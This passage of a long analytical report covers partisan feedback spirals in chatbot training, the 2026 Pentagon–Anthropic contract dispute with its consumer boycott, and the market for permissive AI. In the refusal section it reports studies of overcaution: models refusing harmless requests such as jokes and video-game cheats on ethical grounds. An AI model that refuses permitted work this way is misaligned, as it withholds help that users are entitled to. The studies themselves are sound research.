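The paper's simulation has 5,000 users and four models, but a simplified version with two models, and symmetric positions invented for illustration, shows how the spiral works. The models are at −0.075 and 0.075, with half the users at −0.4 and the other half at 0.4. This version leaves out habit, so only political fit matters.

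A right-leaning user is 0.325 away from the right-hand model and 0.475 away from the left-hand one. The difference of 0.15, multiplied by a, determines how likely she is to choose the closer one. With a at 4, the probability is

1 / (1 + e^−0.6),

or about 65%. By symmetry, 65% of the right-hand model's users are right-leaning and 35% are left-leaning. Their average position is 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.35), or about 0.12. For any a, the formula for this average is

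0.4 × tanh(0.075a),

where tanh is a function that starts at zero and levels off at 1. The audience is further right than the model, so the model moves right, to about 0.0763. The left-hand model moves the same distance left, and the gap between them grows.

When a = 2, users care less about fit, and only 57% of right-leaning users choose the right-hand model. That model's audience averages 0.06, closer to the centre than the model itself. The feedback and the neutral pull therefore both move the model towards the centre, and the gap shrinks.

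| Sensitivity to political fit (a) | Right-leaning users who choose the right-hand model | Average position of its audience | Gap after 1 update (0.150 at the start) | Gap after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 0.06 | 0.147 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 61% | 0.09 | 0.150 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.153 | 0.45 |

The gap grows only if the audience's average position is more than 1.2 times as far from the centre as the model's own, because the audience must also overcome the neutral pull. That happens when a is above roughly 3. With a at 4, the gap settles at about 0.52. By then, 89% of right-leaning users choose the right-hand model, so its audience is nearly as lopsided as those in the training experiment.

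The full simulation, where users' opinions vary and four models start at random positions, behaves similarly. Small initial differences grow when a is 4, and the models almost always keep their original order from left to right. A model that starts slightly to the right of its rivals becomes the conservative one. Shuffling the feedback, so that users choose as before but each model learns from a random set of them, removes most of the growth. User loyalty increases the growth, because a model that keeps the same users keeps getting the same kind of feedback.

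### Are users sensitive enough?

Törnberg and colleagues estimate the sensitivity parameter a from the gaps in choices in Heseltine's experiment, but they first have to assume how far apart politically users think the models are. A given gap in choices implies greater sensitivity if people see only a small political difference between the models.

| Gap between the parties' choices | a, if users place each model 0.10 from the centre | a, if users place each model 0.05 from the centre |
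|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 1.03 | 2.07 |
| 19.9 points | 2.02 | 4.03 |

Only one of the four estimates is above the threshold of 3. It combines the larger gap with the smaller perceived distance, and it is close to 4, the value used in the main simulation. In the simplified case, the gap in choices, as a fraction, has to be more than about three times the models' distance from the centre. A gap of 19.9 points is enough if the models are 0.05 from the centre, where the threshold is about 15 points, but not if they are 0.10 away, where it is about 30.

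The threshold also depends on how companies train. The fine-tuning results give estimated learning rates of about 0.02 with light training and 0.04 to 0.07 with stronger training, which put the threshold anywhere from just under 3 to about 4 in the simplified case. Strengthening the pull towards neutral has a larger effect. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05, as in one of the paper's checks, raises the threshold from 3 to 5, above all the estimates of a. A company that tested each update for political balance and corrected any bias it found could probably stop the spiral, even with a partisan audience.

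Given these numbers, a spiral is possible but not the most likely outcome. According to the paper, the evidence supports scenarios on both sides of the boundary. In the simulation, only politics and habit affect users' choices, whereas real users also consider things like a chatbot's price and ability. Those considerations might already have narrowed the choice gaps in an experiment, but they probably matter more in everyday life.

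### The untested link

Törnberg and colleagues have evidence that politics predicts which existing system people choose, and that partisan feedback can change a model. They haven't tested whether people would notice the differences this feedback produces and choose a model based on them. The Republicans in Heseltine's experiment chose among real products with owners and reputations, not between copies of one model with different training. Törnberg and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people choose between the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies without knowing which is which.

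The result is hard to predict. The copies of Mistral differed on only one question in eight, even though the questions were chosen because the parties disagree about them. Someone who asks about politics now and then might never notice. But if people choose a chatbot by its reputation, sorting could continue without any noticeable difference in the answers. In that case, the models might still drift apart as each learned from its own users, but the drift would not attract more partisans, so the process would not reinforce itself.

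The current market does not show that a spiral is under way either. Grok's clearest shift to the right followed a complaint from its owner, and Gab designed Arya to be conservative. ChatGPT has such a broad range of users that their feedback may already resemble pooled feedback. A smaller product with a strong political reputation would be a better place to look for a spiral, but outsiders would need to know how much of its training uses ratings from its own customers, and companies seldom disclose this.

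Pooling feedback across rival companies could prevent a spiral, but each company would have to give up some of its ability to please its own customers. Törnberg and colleagues suggest doing this through shared reference data or common tests, without exchanging users' private conversations. Someone would still have to decide whose opinions count towards the common standard and how much to protect minority views. Hall sees some merit in letting models differ, because people who can choose feel less coerced and no single company dictates values to everyone. He also asks whether it is good for people to have an AI that only tells them what they already believe.

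## The Pentagon dispute of 2026: consumers and government as rival buyers

A company's reputation can change within days while its assistant's answers stay the same. In late February 2026, Anthropic refused the US military's contract terms, OpenAI signed its own agreement, and some consumers deleted ChatGPT and downloaded Claude. The Pentagon and these consumers were both customers, but they wanted different things from the companies.

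### The terms Anthropic refused

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for the public. The military policy permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

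That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to weapons that select and attack targets without a human mainly because he considered current models too unreliable. He accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

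Two days earlier, Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened either to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive told customers that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.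 He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal message about the dispute.

### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Hegseth's post. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two resemble Anthropic's, yet the contract permits use for "all lawful purposes".

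Anthropic relied on contractual limits that it could not monitor or technically enforce. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording on lawful use but kept the model on cloud servers, where it runs its own safety software and involves staff with security clearance. It argued that this gave better protection than Anthropic's original contract. A US official quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected.

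The contract's weapons clause bars the model from directing weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI maintained that its cloud-only arrangement ruled out fully autonomous weapons even where no such rule exists. It also said the contract would hold the department to the rules in force at signing, even if they were later relaxed.

On 2 March the company and the Pentagon added language barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through the purchase of commercial data, the gap Amodei had described. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. But the amendment covers only "intentional" use and "deliberate" tracking, and Anthropic had also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

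The amendment followed a weekend of public criticism, and OpenAI presented it as clarifying principles both sides already shared. If the criticism prompted it, the amendment may be the protest's most concrete achievement.

### What consumers did

Most of the figures on the consumer reaction come from Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to about four times Friday's number. This figure doesn't measure the share of users who left.

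Lee compares the 295% with an average of 9% over the previous 30 days, also a day-over-day change. Uninstalls can't have grown steadily by 9% a day, or they would have risen thirteenfold in a month. An average of daily percentage changes can be well above zero even when there is no trend. If uninstalls alternate between 100 and 150, for example, they rise by 50% and fall by 33%, an average of about 8%.

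Multiplying the daily changes together gives a better idea of what happened:

| Measure | Reported daily changes | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads, US | +14% Friday, −13% Saturday, −5% Sunday | 6% below Thursday |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | +775% Saturday, +100% Sunday, +480% Monday | From roughly 50 on Friday to over 5,000 on Monday |
| Claude downloads, US | +37% Friday, +51% Saturday | About twice Thursday's number |
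| Claude daily users, US | +12% Friday, +5% Saturday, +8% Sunday | 27% above Thursday |

The surge in one-star reviews started from a very low number, and people can leave a bad review and keep using the app. ChatGPT's downloads jumped on Friday, then fell back to about Thursday's level on Saturday.

Over the four days from 28 February, uninstalls ran at about three times their earlier average, adding about eight days' worth of ordinary uninstalls. Lee doesn't give the underlying number, so nobody can convert this into a count of people. Deleting an app also doesn't close the account or cancel a subscription.

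Claude reached first place in the US App Store on the Saturday, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. A chart position reflects current downloads, so a small app can outrank one with a much larger audience. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times Claude's. If Claude's user base grew by 27% and every new user had left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.5% of its audience.

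Lee puts ChatGPT's daily US users at 2% below the previous week. Visits to its website were down 17%, but that figure compares a Sunday with a Monday, so the weekend could explain much of the fall.

The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, claimed 2.5 million participants. RoboRhythms' *QuitGPT Was Right. But Claude Isn't the Upgrade You Think* describes this total as including people who had cancelled subscriptions, pledged to stop using the app or posted about the boycott. A commenter on the forum thread *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that the sign-up form let one person tick several boxes. Even if all 2.5 million were real and had left for good, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users.

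### What lasted

ChatGPT had been losing market share well before the dispute. Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* gives its share of the US mobile market as 69.1% in January 2025 and 45.3% a year later, while Gemini and Grok both gained more than ten points. The QuitGPT campaign began in January 2026, before OpenAI had a Pentagon deal.

OpenAI kept growing after the boycott and had about a third more weekly users by September. Claude's share of visits to chatbot websites also rose over the year, but these figures are too broad to show how much of its gain came from one weekend in February.

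Data on paying customers are more precise, though they don't isolate the boycott either. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow a panel of Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of the 40,857 who weren't also paying for Claude at the start still had ChatGPT, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who had been paying for both. Those who had been paying for both were also far more likely to end up with only Claude (24.7%) than with only ChatGPT (5.0%).

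People who already paid for both could switch most easily, since they knew the alternative and perhaps had work stored in it. But they made up less than 6% of the panel. If they had stayed with ChatGPT at the same rate as everyone else, retention across the panel would have been 80.4% instead of 80.0%. YipitData gives no figures for an earlier six-month period, so we can't tell whether 80% was unusually low. It also warns that it may have missed some cancellations.

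The dispute may have helped Claude more than it hurt ChatGPT. Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* reports that Claude's free users had grown by more than 60% since January and its paying subscribers had more than doubled in 2026. Part of that growth came before the dispute, but a few hundred thousand new customers matter much more to a small consumer product than to one with 900 million users.

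### Conduct, publicity and other reasons to switch

The order of events suggests that some people were drawn to Claude before they had any reason to punish OpenAI. Claude's downloads rose 37% on the Friday, when Anthropic's refusal was already public and OpenAI's deal was at most a few hours old. Uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped the next day.

Publicity alone could account for part of the rise. The president had just publicly denounced Anthropic, and people who had never heard of Claude may have been curious. US downloads of Gemini, whose maker was not involved in the dispute, also grew faster than usual, by 9%. Anthropic had recently made switching easier by letting users import memories from another assistant. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* mentions both Claude's new models and complaints about ChatGPT's verbosity and sycophancy. Politics may have mattered too, since Democrats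 were already more likely than Republicans to choose Claude.

The contract terms did not change what either assistant said to the public. Someone who moved to Claude that weekend to protest against military surveillance got the same recipes and relationship advice she would have got a week earlier. She was choosing between the companies based on their conduct rather than the values their assistants expressed in conversation.

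A company's conduct can still be evidence about its product. Users can't check most of what an assistant tells them or what its maker does with their data, so they may judge the company by whether it keeps its word when doing so is expensive. Anthropic's refusal was evidence of this kind because it put a government contract at risk. The refusal is much weaker evidence of how often Claude flatters people, because Anthropic gave up nothing on that issue. The boycott therefore shows that some consumers will act in response to a company's principles, but not that they will leave an assistant for being too agreeable.

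### Selling a promise about advertising

A few weeks before the dispute, Anthropic had used another of its principles as a selling point. In its Super Bowl commercials in February, it showed chatbots interrupting personal advice to promote a product, and promised that Claude would stay free of ads. OpenAI was about to test advertising in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that the commercials were funny but dishonest, because OpenAI had ruled out ads that worked that way. He also defended advertising as a way to offer AI to people who can't pay for it.

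OpenAI had promised to label ads and keep them separate from answers, so it could fairly object that the commercials attacked something it said it would never do. But Anthropic's underlying worry about the incentive to prolong conversations was also fair, because that incentive remains even if advertisers don't influence the answers.

The promise also cost Anthropic little, because it had no advertising income to lose. OpenAI had so many non-paying users that it would have given up far more by making the same promise. Customers can verify the promise because they would see any ads, but they can't check in the same way whether an ad-free assistant gives more honest advice.

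The campaign seems to have brought Claude new users, though sources disagree about when. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before the commercials and stayed in the top ten after them. In Lee's data, it ranked 124th on 28 January and was still outside the top 20 on 22 February. In both accounts, Claude had climbed a long way before the Pentagon dispute peaked.

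### The government's demands on values

The Pentagon is one of several federal buyers with views on how AI should behave. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model should be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and acknowledge uncertainty. It should also be ideologically neutral, so developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's example of dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

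The White House budget office followed with purchasing guidance in December 2025. It told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts, collect documents from vendors about how a model works and what uses it allows, and give staff a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures.

A vendor can meet much of this with paperwork, which limits the pressure to retrain a model. Neutrality is also hard to test, because a model may answer a procurement officer differently from a user who has stated her politics. Still, the order, like most of this report, concerns the content of an assistant's answers, while the Pentagon's clause concerned what the customer could do with the assistant. Trump called Anthropic "woke", but the contract dispute had nothing to do with whether Claude leaned left.

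An earlier complaint did concern Claude's behaviour. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. The military had its own version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions. A large customer can often get a version with different values without changing the one that everybody else uses.

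### Two courts on what the Pentagon could do

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The law at issue concerns sabotage by an adversary, and Lin noted that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to pick a different vendor.

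The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the Pentagon two to one on 25 September, applying a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can pose such a risk without any bad motive if it might manipulate a product to deny the department its use. The majority didn't think it mattered that Anthropic lacked a remote off switch, because the company shapes Claude through training and the military can't keep using an old version forever.

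This reasoning largely removes the distinction between a company's conduct and its model's behaviour. If training a model to decline certain tasks can make its developer a security risk, the government can exclude the developer because of the model's values. One of the judges had raised this point at a hearing in May, when he worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

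Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the label. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the case, disagrees. One of its lawyers argues in an AFPI statement that a company can't embed itself in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations, because officials who answer to the public should make those decisions.

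Both concerns have some merit. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Yet the government could have protected its authority by buying from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably take it up. Of the two labels, only the one under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

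### One large customer and many small ones

The Pentagon contract was a small source of revenue for Anthropic. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, which is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. About 417,000 people paying $20 a month would bring in as much. That is less than 1% of ChatGPT's 50 million subscribers, so OpenAI could in principle have lost as much revenue from cancelled subscriptions as a contract of that size would bring in. In Alberto's deliberately high scenario, 10 million users leave, half a million of them paying subscribers, and the lost revenue is about $120 million a year.

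The Pentagon had power beyond withholding its own money because it could also make defence contractors drop Claude. Anthropic therefore feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. Consumers who boycott a company have no comparable way to make others join them.

A large buyer can also say exactly what it wants. Hegseth asked for one contract clause by a set deadline, and he knew that other vendors would agree to it. Competition between AI companies gave the Pentagon alternatives, just as it does for dissatisfied users. The people deleting ChatGPT had no negotiator and hadn't seen the full contract, and OpenAI could only guess which change would bring them back.

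Even so, the government's leverage was limited because it still wanted Anthropic's models. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports in the California court record, the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. But the Pentagon itself went ahead with the break. As of September, it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, and it was introducing versions of leading models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

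## Adult chat, companions and refusals: the demand for permissive AI

The Pentagon wanted Claude to refuse fewer requests, and some ordinary users want the same from AI systems. They ask for erotic fiction, tasteless jokes or, occasionally, help with a crime. A *permissive setting* makes an AI system refuse fewer of these requests. Whether a company gains by offering one depends on how many customers want it and how much the company would lose through lawsuits, new laws and other customers' disapproval.

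### How people rate a refusal

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed votes on 49,938 questions, each with two answers, from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on blind comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier separated refusals on ethical grounds, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from refusals for lack of ability, such as not giving today's gold price because the model had no access to it.

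| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical warning followed by an answer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against an ordinary answer, and refusals for lack of ability won 13%. Pasch suggests that users feel judged when a model calls their request inappropriate, but see a model that lacks access to gold prices as just limited. If so, many models refuse in the way that annoys people most. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 70% of models' refusals gave ethical reasons and only 1% cited a lack of ability.

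Newer experiments also find that people dislike refusals, but the wording matters. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the AI had made up. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, still a low score. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge different ways of handling a doubtful request. Giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

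Users strongly dislike ethical refusals, but these made up only 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data. After adjusting for the models involved and the length of their answers, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points. A model that refuses at the average rate could therefore raise its overall win rate by about one percentage point (0.027 × 37) by never refusing on ethical grounds. A developer near the top of a leaderboard might want that point, but it could probably gain more by improving its other answers.

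Much of the dissatisfaction also comes from refusals that protect nobody. OpenAI's moderation software had not flagged 70% of the requests that the model refused on ethical grounds. These unflagged requests included light-hearted jokes and ways to cheat in video games. A company could grant them without becoming more permissive about dangerous requests.

Voters seemed more forgiving of refusals when the request was illegal than when it was sexual. Refusals won 15% of the time on illegal requests and 5% on sexual ones, but there were only 42 sexual requests, so the 5% is about two wins. Half of the votes on illegal requests were ties, perhaps because both models often refused, and a refusal does better against another refusal than against an answer.

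Developers can use language models instead of people to rate responses in preference training. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that language models acting as judges rate ethical refusals much more favourably than people do. A company that relies on automated raters will therefore feel less pressure to reduce such refusals.

### Whether refused users stop talking

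A vote for the other answer loses a company money only if the voter also uses its product less. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked for an effect of refusals on users' behaviour in two public collections of chatbot conversations. Models answer with some randomness, so the same model may refuse one person's request and grant a nearly identical request from another. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after being refused and after having their request granted.

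The data were good enough to estimate the effect of a refusal for 13 combinations of model and conversation sample. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. A comparison that ignored what users asked for would have exaggerated the effect, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply. Among users of a model called Koala, those it refused were 21 points less likely to continue than the rest, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar requests.

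The effect of a refusal also depends on who is asking. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 7.6 percentage points in a sample of general traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample with more risky requests. With GPT-3.5, users in the riskier sample seemed, if anything, more likely to write again after a refusal. In 78% of their non-blank messages, they repeated the request or pushed it further. An engagement metric would count this persistence in the model's favour.

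Kireyev's measure goes only as far as the next message, so it can't show whether anyone cancelled a subscription or moved to a rival. The figures also may not describe today's assistants well, because the models are old and the effect of a refusal shrank over three successive releases of GPT-4, from 17 points to 13 and then 10. The conversations come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers.

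Users who leave after a refusal can switch to open-weight models. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to estimate how refusals affect market shares. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger shares, but they refused more often, which let weaker open-weight models compete for risky requests. Requiring every company to follow the same rules could therefore increase the proprietary companies' share of the market. Part of the demand for open-weight models may exist only because the leading companies choose to refuse risky requests.

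### Role-play on OpenRouter and ChatGPT

This demand looks very large in usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Role-play, which includes interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters, accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled.

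Most role-play isn't obviously sexual. Across all models, a classifier tagged 15.4% of role-play tokens as adult content and nearly 60% as role-playing games. If the adult share were the same on open-weight models, adult role-play would make up about 8% of their traffic. The real figure could be higher, since the classifier read only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and would miss adult content that appeared later. The sample also came only from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount.

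Not every role-player needs a permissive model, either. Proprietary models still handled 42% of role-play tokens in late 2025, down from about 70% in May. Aubakirova and colleagues believe that lighter content filters attract role-players to open-weight models, but low prices could also attract them. The researchers had no access to the conversations, so they couldn't check.

Role-play is a small share of ChatGPT use. OpenAI and a Harvard economist studied a random sample of 1.58 million messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that only 0.4% concerned games and role-play, a category that included treating the chatbot as an "AI girlfriend". At 2.5 billion messages a day, that share would still be 10 million messages. Another 1.9% of the sample concerned relationships and personal reflection, according to United Nations University's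 *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

Some of the gap comes from what each service allows. ChatGPT restricted erotica at the time, so people who wanted it had reason to go elsewhere. They could also get looser rules by using a model through its developer interface. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) tested sensitive statements on ChatGPT and Gemini and found stricter moderation on both websites than through that interface. OpenRouter's customers, many of them developers or hobbyists, connect to models this way.

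The two studies also measure usage differently, OpenRouter's in tokens and OpenAI's in messages. Suppose a role-play app sends the whole conversation back to the model with every new message, and each exchange adds 400 tokens. A chat of 50 exchanges then uses 510,000 tokens, while 50 separate questions of the same length use 20,000. Both would count as 50 messages in OpenAI's study. The 52% is also a share of open-weight traffic only, which was about a third of OpenRouter's total. Most programming on OpenRouter ran on proprietary models, so leaving them out makes role-play look larger.

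Demand for role-play therefore seems small among the general public but very large in one specialised market. We can't tell from either study how many ordinary ChatGPT users would want erotica if OpenAI offered it.

### OpenAI's plan for erotica

In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that tight rules had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users", and that from December the company would allow more, "like erotica for verified adults" (Storyboard18, *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*). He wanted to treat adult users like adults, but promised different treatment for people in a mental-health crisis. The investor Mark Cuban predicted that parents would abandon ChatGPT as soon as they believed their children could access the material (Roytburg 2025, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*). Altman told his critics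 that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

The company missed the December date, postponed the feature to early 2026, and in March put it on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that engineers struggled to get explicit material from models OpenAI had trained to avoid it, and that when they added sexual content to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios. It also reports that some employees doubted the feature served the company's mission, and that advisers feared users would become unhealthily attached, a danger OpenAI already knew from GPT-4o. One adviser warned of a "sexy suicide coach". At least eight lawsuits already blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths.

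OpenAI also couldn't reliably keep children out. Its software guessed users' ages instead of checking their identity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors could have reached the adult version. OpenAI could have required identity documents for erotica, but many adults would presumably have gone without rather than hand them over.

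Investors objected that the feature offered "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. This is some evidence that demand was modest, since they stood to profit if it was large. But OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and extra revenue that is trivial to it could support several smaller firms. The Next Web notes that such firms already serve the market and attract much less scrutiny.

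OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026 there was still no launch date, and ChatGPT's limits on erotic content remained (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)). ChatGPT kept growing without the feature, though some people may have gone elsewhere for it.

OpenAI made the rules stricter for minors. In August 2026 it began moving every user it identified as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Two months later the child-safety group Common Sense Media found failures in five areas and called the teen version an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI will struggle to persuade such groups that it can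 keep teenagers from using a more permissive version if it can't yet satisfy them with its strictest one.

### Character.AI and xAI

Character.AI had more to lose by restricting minors, because conversation with invented characters was its main product. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats starting 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day. The company cited questions from regulators and news reports about teenagers' use of chatbots. It was also facing lawsuits from several families, including the family of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with one of its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several of the cases.

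Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, said at the time that fewer than 10% of the site's roughly 20 million monthly users had given an age under 18, and that he expected to lose some of them. The company could therefore lose at most 2 million declared minors, plus any teenagers its new age checks caught lying about their age. Heavy users would account for a disproportionate share of the time spent on the site. Still, adults kept their open-ended chats, so Character.AI could remove its greatest legal danger and keep more than 90% of its audience, going by declared ages.

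xAI went the other way. In July 2025 it added animated companions to the Grok app for paying subscribers. The best known, Ani, is a flirtatious woman in the style of Japanese cartoons, and her conversation becomes more sexual as the user earns her affection. The design rewards people for coming back, and OpenAI's advisers would worry about it for the same reason.

It is unclear from Grok's results whether the companions helped it compete. Its market share rose in the year to January 2026, which included their launch, but its growth later stalled. xAI also released new models in that time and promoted Grok on X, so the companions may have had little to do with either change. As a smaller rival, xAI had more reason than OpenAI to seek customers whom the market leader was turning away.

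### Laws, advertisers and business customers

New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a way of responding to suicidal talk and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, adds protections for users the operator knows to be minors. The chatbot must regularly suggest that they take a break, and the operator must take reasonable measures to stop it from showing them sexually explicit images. People harmed by violations of the California law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

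Neither law stops an adult from having an erotic conversation with a chatbot. Some of California's duties apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, so a careless company might prefer not to find out. Other state laws close part of this gap by requiring websites to check visitors' ages before showing sexual material. A company that wants to sell erotica to adults therefore has to pay for age checks and accept that some customers will refuse them.

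Lawsuits put more pressure on a large company than on a small one. A single death can lead to an expensive case even if few people use the feature, and the family will prefer to sue a company that can pay. The maker of a small companion app might close instead. Companies with the least money to compensate anyone they harm therefore have more reason to offer the most permissive products.

Advertisers generally avoid appearing beside explicit material, so erotic chat has to make its money mainly from subscriptions. It could also put off OpenAI's business customers. Suppose that consumers provide $60 of every $100 of OpenAI's revenue and businesses $40, which is close to the actual split. If adult content raised consumer revenue by 5%, OpenAI would gain $3, but losing 7.5% of its business revenue would cancel that gain. A bank could buy a version without erotica, so it would have no practical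 reason to leave, but its managers might not want to explain their choice of supplier. The Next Web lists this risk to the brand among the reasons for dropping the plan.

These pressures discourage companies from allowing any adult content, including conversations that harm nobody. An adult who wants an explicit story about invented adults may have to get it from a small company that protects her data less well.

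### Harm to users and harm to others

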